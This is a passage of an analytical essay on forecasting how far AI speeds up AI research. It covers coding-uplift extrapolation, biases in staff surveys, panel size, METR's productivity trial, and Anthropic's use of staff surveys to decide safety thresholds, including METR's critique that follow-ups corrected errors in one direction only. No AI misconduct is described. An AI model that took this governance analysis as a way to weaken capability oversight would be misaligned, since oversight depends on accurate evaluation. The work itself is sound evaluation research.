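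The corrected doubling time depends heavily on the starting figure. If the earlier survey had given 1.5 instead of 1.25, "uplift minus one" would have grown only sixfold, and the corrected doubling time would have been nearly 5 months. A figure of 1.15 would have shortened it to about 3 months. When uplift is close to 1, the method requires estimates accurate to within a tenth or two, and people can't estimate their own productivity that precisely.

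The full model is more complex because it assumes that the doubling time shrinks as AI approaches the automation of all coding, and it lets AI speed up its own improvement. Kokotajlo was struck that uplift, time horizons and revenue all gave him basically the same date for the automated coder, which made him slightly more confident. The agreement deserves some weight, because he set the inputs before seeing the results. But he made all the guesses himself, and the team acknowledged that its members might have been subconsciously biased towards values that confirmed their views. Lifland had seen the simple uplift model's results before choosing his uplift parameters. Halstead found the combined model too confident, and lowered its 70% probability of an automated coder by January 2030 to 60%. All these forecasts assume that companies go as fast as is technically feasible and that governments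 don't slow them down.

### Does a constant bias matter?

The update acknowledges that Anthropic's employees probably overestimate their uplift, but argues that this would not affect the doubling time much unless the bias had grown significantly between the surveys. If so, biased answers would still be useful, but whether the argument holds depends on what stays constant between surveys.

Suppose staff always report three times the true gain from AI, where gain means uplift minus one. Reported uplifts of 1.25 and 4 would then correspond to true uplifts of about 1.08 and 2. The gain grew 12-fold in both pairs, so the doubling time is right. The reported level is still too high, and with a 5-month doubling time, an extrapolation that started at 4 instead of 2 would predict the automated coder about eight months too soon. Kokotajlo avoids this by estimating the current level separately.

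If staff instead inflate uplift itself by a fixed factor, the doubling time is wrong too. Suppose true uplift rises from 1.1 to 1.5 and people report one and a half times the true figure, or 1.65 and then 2.25. The true gain (uplift minus 1) grows from 0.1 to 0.5, which is 2.3 doublings, but the reported gain grows from 0.65 to 1.25, which is only 0.9 doublings. Someone who trusted the reports would think the trend was less than half as fast as it is. So although the employees are exaggerating, this bias makes forecasts of the automated coder too late, at least if the estimate of the current level is right.

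The table applies several kinds of bias to the Anthropic figures, with the correction for Mythos included.

| What staff did | True uplift behind reports of 1.25 and 4 | Doublings of the true gain | True doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported accurately | 1.25 and 4 | 3.6 | 3.5 months |
| Tripled the gain both times | 1.08 and 2 | 3.6 | 3.5 months |
| Multiplied uplift by 1.2 both times | 1.04 and 3.3 | 5.8 | 2.2 months |
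| Exaggerated only in the later survey | 1.25 and 2 | 2 | 6.3 months |

Staff can't have inflated their uplift by a large fixed factor in this case. If they had overstated it by a factor of 1.5 on both occasions, the true figure behind the 1.25 would have been 0.83, meaning AI was slowing them down. "Uplift minus one" would then have been negative, so it could not have been doubling.

Kokotajlo's own estimate that current uplift is 2 fits both the second and fourth rows of the table. The automated coder is about 15 months away with the doubling time in the second row and about 27 months away with the one in the fourth. Knowing today's uplift would not show which is correct. That depends on whether AI had made staff 1.08 or 1.25 times as productive at the time of the earlier survey, which nobody can measure now.

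The bias may change as AI improves. In a survey about AI use, METR (2026) asked separately about speed (how much longer the same tasks would take without AI) and value (what respondents, their teams or their leaders would find valuable). More capable AI makes it easier to do extra tasks that raise speed but add little value. If employees report speed and the forecaster needs value, the exaggeration could grow with each new model, as in the last row of the table. METR also notes that measures of speed leave out more valuable work that AI makes possible for the first time, which has the opposite effect.

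In December 2025, Kokotajlo wrote that he would prefer to extrapolate coding uplift if there were a high-quality study of it every six months. When the team adopted the method the following summer, the doubling time still depended mainly on two rounds of staff answers and the forecasters' corrections to them.

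## How much does it matter who is asked, and how many?

Even if every panelist had understood every question, a different five or eight people would have given different answers. If a panel is a random sample from a larger population, such as all researchers at leading AI companies, a forecaster can calculate how much answers would vary by chance from one panel to another. None of the small panels was a random sample, so this calculation gives the minimum uncertainty a forecaster should assume.

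### What five answers can show

A person chosen at random is as likely to answer above the population's median as below it. All five members of a random panel will therefore answer above the median one time in 32, and all five below it equally often. The other 94% of the time, the median lies between the panel's lowest and highest answers. With a larger panel, the forecaster can ignore the most extreme answers and still be about as confident that the median lies within the range of the rest.

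| Panel size | Answers on either side of the population's median | Chance that the median lies between them |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Lowest and highest | 94% |
| 8 | 2nd and 7th | 93% |
| 12 | 3rd and 10th | 96% |

This works for any distribution of answers, but it requires the individual answers, which Kokotajlo and Lifland did not publish for their eight-person survey. The five estimates of the current progress multiplier range from about 1.08 to 2. Even if those five people had been a random sample, the typical researcher's estimate of the gain from AI could be anywhere from about 8% to 100%.

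Forethought's five interviews produced a similarly wide range of answers. Kokotajlo and Lifland started from the average answer and got a multiplier of 25 for the superhuman AI researcher. They would have got 7.5 if they had started from the lowest answer and 100 if they had started from the highest.

Interviewing two or three more people would not have made the estimate much more precise. If AI company staff in general disagree as much as Forethought's interviewees did, a forecaster would need to ask about 25 randomly chosen staff to estimate the geometric mean of all staff's answers to within a factor of 1.5, with 95% confidence. Getting within a factor of 1.25 would take about 80. Even then, the forecaster would only know what staff believe, and they could all be wrong.

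### The choice of average

One of the five estimates of the current multiplier is much higher than the others, so the result depends on how a forecaster averages them. The table shows the effect in the simple model from the previous section, where "uplift minus one" doubles every five months. That model uses coding uplift, not the progress multiplier, so the dates only illustrate how sensitive the model is to the averaging method.

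| Average of the five answers | Result | How much earlier the automated coder arrives than with the median |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 1.2 | – |
| Geometric mean of the gains (multiplier minus one) | 1.23 | 1 month |
| Geometric mean of the multipliers | 1.31 | 3 months |
| Arithmetic mean | 1.35 | 4 months |

The person who answered 2 contributes 58% of the total gain the five reported. If this person misread the question, the median offers the best protection against the mistake. But if they were the only one who had made full use of the latest tools, the median ignores most of what they knew. We can't tell from the five answers alone which is true.

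Forecasters often use the geometric mean to average multipliers, but near 1 it matters whether they apply it to the multipliers or to the gains (the multipliers minus 1). Multipliers of 1.05 and 1.2 are close together on a logarithmic scale, but the second gain is four times the first. A model that extrapolates the gain should arguably use the geometric mean of the gains, which gives a multiplier of 1.23 instead of 1.31. Still, the choice of average matters less here than the size of the panel. Replacing the lowest of the five answers with the highest would bring the forecast arrival of the automated coder forward by about 19 months.

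Forecasters also have to decide whether disagreement within the panel should make the model's input more uncertain. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) combined people's forecasts in two ways. For economists' forecasts of annual economic growth up to 2030 under rapid AI progress, taking the median of everyone's 10th percentiles and the median of everyone's 90th percentiles gave an 80% interval of 1.2% to 5.5%. Mixing everyone's full distributions gave 1.2% to 6.4%, because the mixture includes disagreement between people as well as each person's own uncertainty. Karger and colleagues used the medians for their main results, citing evidence that they may be more accurate, and the mixture to study disagreement.

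With a panel of five, it matters more whether the distribution expresses the scatter of individual answers or only uncertainty about the population's geometric mean. For Forethought's answers, a lognormal distribution has a 90% interval of roughly 0.9 to 27 in the first case and about 1.9 to 13 in the second. Kokotajlo and Lifland used 1.25 to 20, which is between the two.

### Errors that people share

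A larger panel reduces chance errors because one person's overestimate tends to cancel out another's underestimate. Errors that everyone shares don't cancel out. If r is the correlation between any two panelists' errors, a panel of n people is only as informative as a smaller number of independent people:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

With twelve experts and a correlation of 0.5, the effective number is 12 / 6.5, or about 1.8. As the panel grows, the effective number approaches 1/r, so at this correlation even a thousand experts would count as no more than two independent ones.

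| Panel size | r = 0 | r = 0.1 | r = 0.2 | r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 3.6 | 2.8 | 1.7 |
| 8 | 8 | 4.7 | 3.3 | 1.8 |
| 12 | 12 | 5.7 | 3.8 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 100 | 9.2 | 4.8 | 2.0 |

Nobody has measured r for AI company staff. It is also hard to estimate from a panel's answers, because disagreement between panelists reflects only the errors they don't share. If twelve people's errors have a correlation of 0.5, the true uncertainty about their average is 3.6 times as large as one would calculate from their disagreement. Similar answers may therefore mean that the panelists are all close to the truth or that they all made the same mistake.

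Large groups sometimes make the same mistake. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025) reports predictions by 34 economists and 54 machine-learning experts for the METR experiment in which AI slowed programmers down. On average, the economists expected AI to cut the time per task by 39%, and the machine-learning experts expected 38%. Averaging over dozens of people had removed most of the individual errors but not the shared one, and the close agreement between the two professions would have looked like confirmation to anyone who didn't know the result.

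### Why AI company staff may share errors

Forecasters found many of their panelists through friends and professional networks, and people who know one another have often read the same forecasts and heard the same arguments. Field and colleagues recruited 10 of their 25 participants through contacts or recommendations, and tried to limit this overlap by asking participants to suggest people who might disagree with them.

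Inviting people at random only partly prevents a biased sample, because most of them decline. Karger and colleagues randomly selected research and engineering staff from two lists, one of leading AI developers and one of heavily funded AI companies. They sent about 2,200 invitations, though some people may have been on both lists. Thirty people completed the survey, and 27 of them met the criteria for inclusion. The survey took eight hours on average and paid $100 an hour, so it may have attracted people with more free time or a stronger interest in the subject than their colleagues.

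Karger and colleagues could check for this kind of bias among economists, whose careers are easier to look up. Those who took part were younger, less experienced and more often based in Europe than those invited. Correcting for experience and location barely changed the results. The study had too few company employees for a similar correction, and Karger and colleagues say their results describe the people who took part, not AI company staff in general. No such correction can account for views on AI that the organisers don't know about.

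Workplace culture may also make colleagues' errors more alike. All the company researchers interviewed by Field and colleagues said their colleagues regularly discussed AI that improves itself, and some said their leaders encouraged this. Some academics described the opposite pressure, and one said that anyone who raised the idea of an intelligence explosion in academic circles risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". Participants generally reported that colleagues at similar institutions thought as they did. If so, asking five people from five companies would be more informative than asking five from one.

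Commercial interests could also push many answers in the same direction. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) says that much of the evidence on AI's role in AI research comes from researchers at leading companies, who have incentives to emphasise AI's contribution. This concern is more serious for figures that companies publish than for anonymous answers to a forecaster. Chan and colleagues note that some companies might share positive survey results for recruitment and marketing. Selective publication would bias the public evidence even if every employee answered honestly.

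Estimates can also be biased downwards. Chan and colleagues suggest that researchers may understate AI's part in important decisions to protect their reputations. They also expect that staff will overestimate the benefits of AI tools at first because the tools are novel, but could later underestimate them as familiarity raises expectations. Staff who adopt the same tools at the same time could therefore make the same error.

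Confidentiality makes the estimates harder to check. An employee who has seen a company's productivity records or logs of code changes may not be allowed to cite them, so outsiders can't tell whether an estimate is based on measurements or a general impression. Writing for Redwood Research, Greenblatt proposed that independent organisations run the same survey at several companies, and that Anthropic publish the exact question and how long employees spent answering it. This would help readers judge the answers, though the results of an independent survey would still depend on who agreed to take part.

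### The case for a small panel of insiders

Greenblatt would rather ask well-informed employees than an unbiased sample. The best argument for this is that if most people misunderstand a question, a large random sample will produce a precise estimate of the wrong quantity. He believes that Anthropic employees who have thought about serial labour acceleration in some detail would put it closer to 1.5 than to the 4 from the company's survey. If he became convinced that the true figure was 4, his median forecast for the arrival of the automated coder would fall from four years away to about 1.3 years.

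A small, well-informed panel can be more accurate than a large survey if its members share less bias. Suppose employees in general overstate uplift by a factor of 1.5. The average of a thousand answers will then be almost exactly 1.5 times too high. If five well-informed employees share no bias and are each typically off by a factor of 1.3, their average will typically be off by a factor of only 1.12. But if the five also share a bias of 1.5, their average will be no better than the large survey's.

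Lifland would give by far the most weight to researchers at the leading companies. When a reader suggested a new survey on the current progress multiplier, he predicted that others would generally report larger speed-ups, because he thought their work was less limited by compute and sometimes involved less expertise and more new projects, where AI helps most. By saying this before anyone had collected new answers, he made it harder to adjust the weights later to suit the results.

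Even so, deciding who counts as an insider can affect a small panel's result. The lowest of the five answers to the earlier survey came from someone who no longer worked at a leading company. Leaving this person out would raise the median from 1.2 to 1.25. In the simple uplift model, the automated coder would then arrive one to two months earlier.

Choosing well-informed insiders should reduce errors from misreading definitions, ignoring compute and not knowing how leading companies work. It helps much less with questions about situations nobody has experienced, such as a company whose staff think 30 times as fast. Insiders may also share more errors than a random sample would. Greenblatt wants respondents who are interested in AI forecasting, and such people have probably read many of the forecasts the survey is supposed to inform. Organisers who choose people for their understanding may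 also choose those who reason as the organisers do.

### How different groups compare

If groups with different backgrounds and incentives give similar answers, one group's culture is less likely to explain the result. In the 2025 pilot, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute asked eight experts and ten superforecasters how likely it was that effective compute would grow as much in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from the start of 2018 to the start of 2024. The median was 20% among the experts and 8% among the superforecasters.

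Most of this gap closed when both groups assumed that AI would outperform human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month. The superforecasters' median rose to 18%, while the experts' barely changed, at 20.5%. The groups therefore seem to have disagreed mostly about whether AI would become that capable, and less about what would follow. But they diverged when they instead assumed that a panel of experts agreed AI could replace human researchers. The experts then thought a threefold acceleration was more likely than not, while some superforecasters remained much more sceptical.

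The pilot can't show what AI company employees think. The organisers chose the experts for their experience in AI research or forecasting, and METR says they were not representative of AI experts in general. At least three of the eight had no research experience in machine learning and no relevant advanced degree. METR also warns that some of the medians are fragile, because participants' answers to several questions differed by several orders of magnitude.

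Other publications have nevertheless relied on these 18 people's estimates. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses their medians to illustrate expert disagreement about acceleration. Cunningham and colleagues list the "8–20% chance" among the best evidence that AI progress will accelerate. The two ends of that range are medians, so it doesn't show how widely the participants disagreed.

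Field and colleagues compared company researchers with academics. The company researchers mostly saw a clear path to automating AI research through steady improvements, while the academics more often expected fundamental obstacles that would require new ideas. The four former company researchers had mixed views.

The company researchers may know more. One former employee said that people inside the companies had seen many past objections turn out to be false. But participants also said that "deep believers" tend to leave academia for the companies. If so, the difference could have existed before they saw any inside information. Sceptical participants added that companies have an incentive to exaggerate because they depend on investors. Asking researchers for estimates before they join a company and again a year later could help separate the effect of experience from that of selection, but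 it would not separate experience from pressure to agree with colleagues.

The survey by Karger and colleagues compared more groups and found smaller differences. It ran from October 2025 to February 2026 and covered economists, AI company staff, AI policy researchers, superforecasters and the general public. Most of its results group the 27 company employees with 25 policy researchers as "AI experts". In the survey's rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030.

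| Group | Chance of the rapid scenario (middle half of answers) | Annual US economic growth in 2045–2049 if it happens (median, with 80% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Economists | 7% to 20% | 3.5% (1.0% to 7.0%) |
| AI experts | 5% to 20% | 5.3% (2.3% to 9.3%) |
| Superforecasters | 5% to 15% | 4.0% (1.0% to 7.0%) |
| General public | 5% to 25% | 4.5% (2.5% to 7.1%) |

AI experts and economists gave similar probabilities for rapid progress, but the AI experts expected it to have a larger effect on economic growth. Karger and colleagues conclude that differences between groups are small compared with disagreement within them. If the same is true of takeoff parameters, the estimate from a panel of five could depend more on which individuals are chosen than on which group they come from.

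That is a big assumption, because the survey was about the economy, where everyone can refer to decades of data. Karger and colleagues think respondents may have relied too heavily on the historical figures in the survey, which would have made the groups look more alike than they are. Respondents have no such common starting point when they are asked about research with a tenth of the compute. The published comparison also combines company staff with policy researchers, which could hide a difference between the two.

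The comparison most closely related to takeoff comes from AI 2027. Kokotajlo and Lifland asked professional forecasters at the company FutureSearch to estimate two steps in the AI 2027 forecast. Four forecasters estimated the first step and three estimated the second.

| Step | AI 2027 | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder to superhuman AI researcher | 0.3 years | 0.55 years |
| Superhuman to superintelligent AI researcher | 0.3 years | 1 year |
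| Superhuman to superintelligent AI researcher, with human researchers only | 19 years | 11.5 years |

Adding the medians for the first two rows gives about 7 months for AI 2027 and 19 months for FutureSearch. The last row helps explain the difference. FutureSearch's forecasters thought human researchers would need less time for the second step than Kokotajlo and Lifland thought, yet they expected it to take longer with AI. Dividing the human-only time by the time with AI gives an average speed-up of about 63 for AI 2027 and 12 for FutureSearch. The two groups therefore disagreed mainly about how much AI would speed up research, which Kokotajlo and Lifland had estimated with the help of staff surveys.

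A ratio of medians is only a rough guide, and the FutureSearch forecasters may have allowed for delays that AI 2027's simulation left out. The upper end of their interval for the second step was 2.1 years, compared with about 6 for AI 2027 after correcting the apparent misprint, so giving longer estimates doesn't mean they thought a very slow takeoff more likely. There were also only three of them. Even if they had been a random sample, there would be only a 75% chance that the median view of forecasters like them lay between their lowest and highest answers.

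## How do employees' own estimates of AI speed-up compare with measurements?

Nobody can check a panel's guess about a company whose staff think 30 times as fast, but researchers can try to measure AI's effect on work today and compare it with what employees report. If employees misjudge even the present effect, forecasters have less reason to trust their answers about hypothetical companies.

### A trial in which developers misjudged their own speed

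METR's randomised trial from the first half of 2025 is still the cleanest comparison. Sixteen experienced developers completed 246 tasks in open-source projects they knew well, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. The developers expected AI to cut the time per task by 24%, and afterwards they estimated that it had cut the time by 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer when the developers could use AI.

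The developers estimated that AI cut their time by 20%, which would make them 1.25 times as fast, but they actually took 19% longer, which made them 0.84 times as fast. They therefore overestimated their speed with AI by a factor of about 1.5. This was clearly an error, since the estimate and the measurement covered the same people, tasks and quantity.

The error may not be the same size for AI company staff today. The developers used the AI of early 2025, and METR's Kwa attributes part of the slowdown to inexperience with it. But the developers thought AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down, even though they had just finished the work they were judging.

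METR could not simply repeat the trial with newer tools, because too many developers refused to work without AI. Kwa takes the refusals as a sign that the true speed-up is now large. But developers may also prefer working with AI because it is easier or more fun, as Kwa notes about writing code, so the refusals are weaker evidence of a large speed-up than they seem.

### Anthropic's surveys of its own staff

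Anthropic has published staff estimates in several of its system cards, which describe a new model's abilities and safety tests. For the *System Card* (2025) on Claude Opus 4.5, 18 technical employees each spent more than two hours trying the model on their own research tasks. They took notes, estimated their productivity gain, and said whether the model could completely automate a junior machine-learning researcher.

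Most of the 18 came from the 30 heaviest users of Claude Code, the company's coding tool. For Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) on Claude Opus 4.6, the company surveyed a wider group because it thought heavy users' work might be unusually easy to automate. It also changed the replacement question, now asking staff whether there was a more than 50% chance that better tooling could turn the model into a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months.

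| Model | Respondents | Could it replace an entry-level researcher? | Productivity with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 18, mostly heavy users | None said yes; 2 called it nearly a replacement, with caveats | Median 2 times, mean 3.2 times |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 16, from a wider range of roles | 2 said already, 3 likely within three months, 11 unlikely | Median 2 times, mean 2.5 times, range 1.3 to 8 |
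| Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) | 18 for the replacement question; number not given for productivity | 1 said already, 4 saw a 50% chance within three months | Geometric mean about 4 times |

Individual estimates vary widely around the averages. In the Opus 4.5 survey, half of the respondents reported productivity gains below 100%. The mean gain was 220%, so the other half must have reported an average gain of at least 340%, which is 4.4 times their productivity without AI.

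The surveys also make a poor time series because Anthropic changed whom it asked. In an earlier survey, on Claude Sonnet 4.5, six of the seven participating researchers gave figures: gains of 15%, 20%, 20%, 30%, 40% and about 100%, with a median of 25%. Two months later the median was 100%, but Anthropic was by then surveying its heaviest users. When it widened the sample for Opus 4.6, the median stayed the same and the mean fell, although the model was better. The 1.25 that forecasters used to calculate how fast uplift is growing matches the Sonnet 4.5 median, so it apparently comes from six answers.

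The figure for Mythos Preview is also a different kind of average, a geometric mean, which is never higher than the ordinary mean of the same answers. The ordinary mean for Mythos Preview was therefore at least 4, compared with 2.5 for Opus 4.6, so the reported gains rose sharply in about two months. Outsiders can't tell how much of this rise was due to the model without knowing who answered and exactly what they answered.

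### How the answers affect safety decisions

Anthropic uses these surveys to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which ties stricter safeguards to more dangerous capabilities. Until early 2026, the relevant threshold was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at the company. Anthropic had relied on automated tests to show that its models fell short. After Opus 4.5 roughly reached the pass marks, the company also used staff opinion as evidence. Internal teams write and review a report on the model, and the company's Responsible Scaling Officer and chief executive make the decision.

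For Opus 4.5, Anthropic set a rule that the survey would count as evidence against the model having crossed the threshold if fewer than half of the participants thought it could automate a junior researcher and their median productivity estimate was below 3 times. Both conditions held. If the median had been 4, the survey would no longer have counted as evidence against crossing, but it would not have shown that the model had crossed. Anthropic set no such rule for Opus 4.6, and it had revised the policy by the time it assessed Mythos Preview.

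Anthropic based its decision on Opus 4.6 mainly on the 16 staff's answers. It contacted all five who had given a worrying answer about replacement, partly because several had contradicted themselves, for example by reporting very little uplift. It concluded that they either had been thinking of an easier threshold or became more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It then reported that none of the 16 believed the model met the threshold.

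METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) criticises this survey in detail:

- One of the five never directly answered the question again, so Anthropic could not accurately report that nobody thought the model met the threshold.
- The lowest answer on offer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". An employee who saw a 45% chance and one who saw none had to tick the same box.
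- The survey's introduction told staff that it was one of the main inputs for ruling the higher safety level in or out. The table with the key question referred to capabilities that "we don't expect to see" within three months.
- Anthropic followed up only with people whose answers implied a higher risk. Some of the 11 others may have misread the question too, but nobody asked them, so the follow-up could correct mistakes in only one direction.

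METR saw no sign that Anthropic had put strong pressure on the five, though it read only summaries of the conversations. It agreed that Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of this kind, but mainly because of other evidence, such as its own tests and months of public use. It also noted that AI could greatly speed up research without replacing researchers, for example by doing all the experiments while people set the direction. A takeoff model needs an estimate of that speed-up, which a question about replacement doesn't provide.

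Under the revised policy, a model crosses the new threshold if it can substitute for all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if automating research dramatically accelerates AI progress, for example by doubling its pace. Anthropic did not ask the staff who thought Mythos Preview could replace a junior researcher to clarify their answers, though it suspected that doing so would have lowered the numbers again. It relied mostly on the judgement of its Responsible Scaling Officer, which was based on talking to employees and watching them work. Anthropic concluded that Mythos Preview had not crossed the threshold, but with less confidence than for any earlier model.

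### What does "4 times" mean?

Anthropic asked technical staff how much Mythos Preview raised their productivity compared with having no AI. The answers varied widely, with a geometric mean of about 4x. The company wrote that it took this figure seriously and that the figure matched its own experience of the model. It also estimated that overall AI progress had sped up by less than a factor of two, and in a passage quoted by Kwa, it called the acceleration "well short of a sustained, AI-attributable doubling".

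These statements are consistent because faster staff still have to wait for compute. Anthropic did not publish how it converts uplift into progress, but its estimate that doubling the speed of progress would take an uplift of about 40 allows a rough reconstruction. If progress is a simple power of uplift, the exponent is about 0.19, and an uplift of 4 makes progress about 1.3 times as fast, compared with 1.75 under Greenblatt's formula.

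In his article for Redwood Research, Greenblatt doubted both the figure of 4 and the conversion. He thought a serial acceleration of about 5 would double progress, and he understood the AI Futures Project's model to require about 8. Both are far below an uplift of 40. If Anthropic's 40 refers to the same quantity, the company must be using a very different model of AI research for its safety decisions. Greenblatt wanted Anthropic to publish that model or let outsiders review it.

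He offered no measurement to support his own guess of about 1.55, and he had little evidence to base it on because few people outside Anthropic could use Mythos Preview. Part of his complaint was that Anthropic had published very few details of its survey, which was almost the only direct public evidence of how much the model was speeding up research. He wanted those details, and he also wanted to know how large particular leaders, such as the company's co-founder Jared Kaplan, believe the speed-up is.

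Survey questions about serial acceleration have problems of their own, because respondents have to compare two companies that do different work. A reader commenting at Redwood Research noted that staff who worked faster but had no AI would still write less code than staff with AI do now, and would spend more time on other things.

Anthropic had a second reason to think that AI had not doubled its progress. The company combines many tests into a single capability score, which had recently risen between 1.86 and 4.3 times as fast as before, depending on where the company placed the start of the change. After interviewing the people involved, Anthropic attributed the faster rise to human research done without significant help from AI. It shared more details with outside reviewers but could not publish them. Its explanation of the measured trend therefore relied on staff testimony, and researchers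 may understate AI's part in their own discoveries.

Anthropic added that any AI help in building Mythos Preview must have come from older models, so the trend did not show what Mythos Preview itself could do. Greenblatt thought this argument supported the opposite conclusion, because if weaker models had already caused a large acceleration, a stronger model should cause a larger one.

Anthropic also reported that in the first weeks of use, its staff made several claims that Mythos Preview had independently delivered a major research contribution. When the company followed up, it found that the contributions were real but smaller than staff had thought, and that in some cases the model had carried out a plan that a person had written. It followed up only on positive claims, so it would not have noticed contributions that staff had overlooked.

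Later models have not changed its conclusion. In June 2026, Anthropic wrote that the research ability of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 was well below that of its human engineers and in line with the expected trend. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published in September, reports that internal measures still show no sustained doubling of progress due to AI.

### METR's survey and its analysis of transcripts

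Respondents to METR's 2026 survey estimated that AI had doubled the value of their work by March 2026. Looking back, they estimated 1.3 times for March 2025, and they expected 2.5 times by March 2027. By these estimates, the gain from AI more than tripled in the first year, from 30% to 100%, but would grow by only half in the second, to 150%.

The estimate for March 2025 falls in the period of METR's trial, which found a slowdown. Both results can be right, since the survey covered other kinds of workers and asked about value, not time. But METR suspects the survey answers are too high. Its staff gave lower estimates than any other group it studied, probably because they knew about the trial. An early look at the public work of people who reported especially large gains also suggested exaggeration.

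Knowing about the trial may have helped METR's staff estimate more accurately, or made them reluctant to report real gains. Either way, people's estimates of their own productivity can depend on what they have read about other people's productivity.

METR (2026) also tried to estimate the speed-up from 5,305 Claude Code transcripts that seven of its technical staff produced in January 2026. An AI model estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed for each task without AI, and METR compared this with the time the employee had spent. The estimated times without AI were about 1.5 to 13 times as long as the time spent.

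The study's author considers these figures a soft upper limit and thinks the true productivity gain is substantially lower. The transcripts cover only work that people chose to do with AI, which probably includes the tasks where it helps most and some that nobody would have done by hand. Like employees' own estimates, the method relies on a guess about how long the work would have taken without AI, but an AI makes the guess.

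### Eight times as much code

Kwa estimated Anthropic's uplift from its code output in July 2026, without using its productivity survey. The company had reported that its contributors merged 8 times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa treated a researcher's output as a Cobb-Douglas function of code and everything else:

research output = code^β × other work^(1−β)

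Here β is the share of time that researchers spent coding before AI. If they spent half their time coding, and now produce 8 times as much code and the same amount of other work, their output is 8^0.5, or about 2.8, times as high, which is a serial acceleration from coding alone.

Kwa used a CES function to test whether the overall uplift depends on how easily code and other work can replace each other, and found that it hardly does. If code is of little use without other work (an elasticity of 0.5), researchers will move time from coding to other work as coding gets faster, so they would write 8 times as much code only if AI made coding about 23 times as fast. The overall uplift is then 2.75. If code can largely replace other work (an elasticity of 2), they will spend most of their time coding, so a coding speed-up of 4.8 is enough to write 8 times as much code, and the overall uplift is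 2.91.

This stability is partly luck, because the elasticity has almost no effect when code output has grown by a factor near 7.4, and 8 is close to that. The argument also assumes that researchers divide their time in whatever way most helps their research.

AI probably speeds up writing routine code more than writing important code. When Kwa allowed for this, the estimate fell to between 2.33 and 2.66. Overall, he judged that coding agents make Anthropic's researchers a little over twice as productive, with 2.5 as a reasonable central estimate.

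#### Is it really eight times as much?

AI may write more lines of code than a person would for the same purpose. Kwa roughly corrected for this using METR's 2025 trial, where ten developers had completed tasks both with and without AI. They wrote an estimated 1.83 times as many lines when they could use AI (95% confidence interval 1.22 to 2.57). Dividing by 1.83 reduces the 8-fold increase to 4.4, and Kwa's estimate of the uplift falls to between 1.84 and 2.08.

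Kwa doubted that verbosity could explain much more than this. Anthropic's code output per person rose from 2.5 times the old level at the end of 2025 to 5.8 times in the next quarter and 8 times in the quarter after that. AI was already writing most of the code at the end of 2025, and in his experience the newer models were not much more verbose.

The usefulness of code is harder to check than its length. Kwa's colleagues at METR use AI to produce a lot of code that they would never have written by hand, such as a tool that draws the dependencies between a project's tasks. Researchers may also spend more time on code than their research needs because they enjoy it. Such code adds to the total but contributes little to research. Kwa thought these effects would have to be very large to bring the uplift below 2.

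His colleague Nate Rush disagreed. Rush argued that if AI code is 1.5 times as long and about half of it has very little value, the real increase is closer to 2.5-fold and the argument no longer holds. The square root of 2.5 is about 1.6, almost exactly Greenblatt's guess. Rush also objected to drawing such a strong conclusion from a single metric.

The estimate depends even more on β. Kwa chose one half because it was roughly the median of the values that people he asked found reasonable, so his alternative to a survey still relies on a small, informal one. The table applies the simple formula to other values of β.

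| Real increase in code | 30% of time on coding before AI | 50% | 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 times (as reported) | 1.9 | 2.8 | 4.3 |
| 4.4 times (corrected for verbosity) | 1.6 | 2.1 | 2.8 |
| 2.5 times (Rush's suggestion) | 1.3 | 1.6 | 1.9 |

Kwa acknowledged that β is very uncertain and that a more thorough analysis should vary it. The result could also be too low, because his basic estimate would rise from 2.8 to 3.2 if AI made researchers 1.3 times as fast at everything else. Anthropic could narrow the range considerably by measuring how its researchers divide their time and by checking samples of code for length and usefulness.

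### Output per employee and AI's share of research

Anthropic's *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, October 2026) found that employees produced more after they adopted new AI tools. According to Financial Express' *From AI agents to IPO ambitions*, the number of code commits (saved sets of changes) per engineer grew 5.1-fold between December 2025 and May 2026. Contracts processed per legal employee grew 3.1-fold, deals per salesperson 1.7-fold, and hires per recruiter 1.4-fold.

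The smaller increases are for output that is harder to inflate, since a company gains nothing by processing contracts it doesn't need. But a salesperson at a fast-growing company may close more deals because customers want the product, whether or not the salesperson uses AI. Wilmers and colleagues compared 192 engineers who adopted coding agents with 74 who did not, and found that code output rose sharply after adoption. However, the engineers chose when to adopt, and someone who starts using an agent at the beginning of a big coding project would have written more code anyway.

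A great deal of AI labour can produce only a modest gain because people's attention is limited. By August 2026, employees' agents were working about six hours for every human hour, and 19 in the research organisations. Wilmers and colleagues found that people's attention had become the bottleneck, and that even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents wrote. Infobae's *Anthropic redujo a la mitad la contratación de empleados jóvenes* (2026) reports that employees also spent 20% more time in meetings than a year earlier.

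Infobae also mentions an internal survey from April 2026 in which 27% of employees said that Claude had made them more productive. Another 20% said their job had changed from doing tasks to managing AI agents, which suggests that staff were describing how their work had changed. If so, the 73% who didn't mention higher productivity may have mentioned something else, and the survey may not contradict the fourfold gain reported in the same month.

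Anthropic and OpenAI have also begun to publish measures of automation. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, so a change in how those models rate it could look like a change in automation. If Claude took over 26% of the work people used to do, and this took none of their time, they could do the rest 1.35 times as fast. The real gain could be lower, because supervision takes time, or higher, because Claude also helps with the work it doesn't lead.

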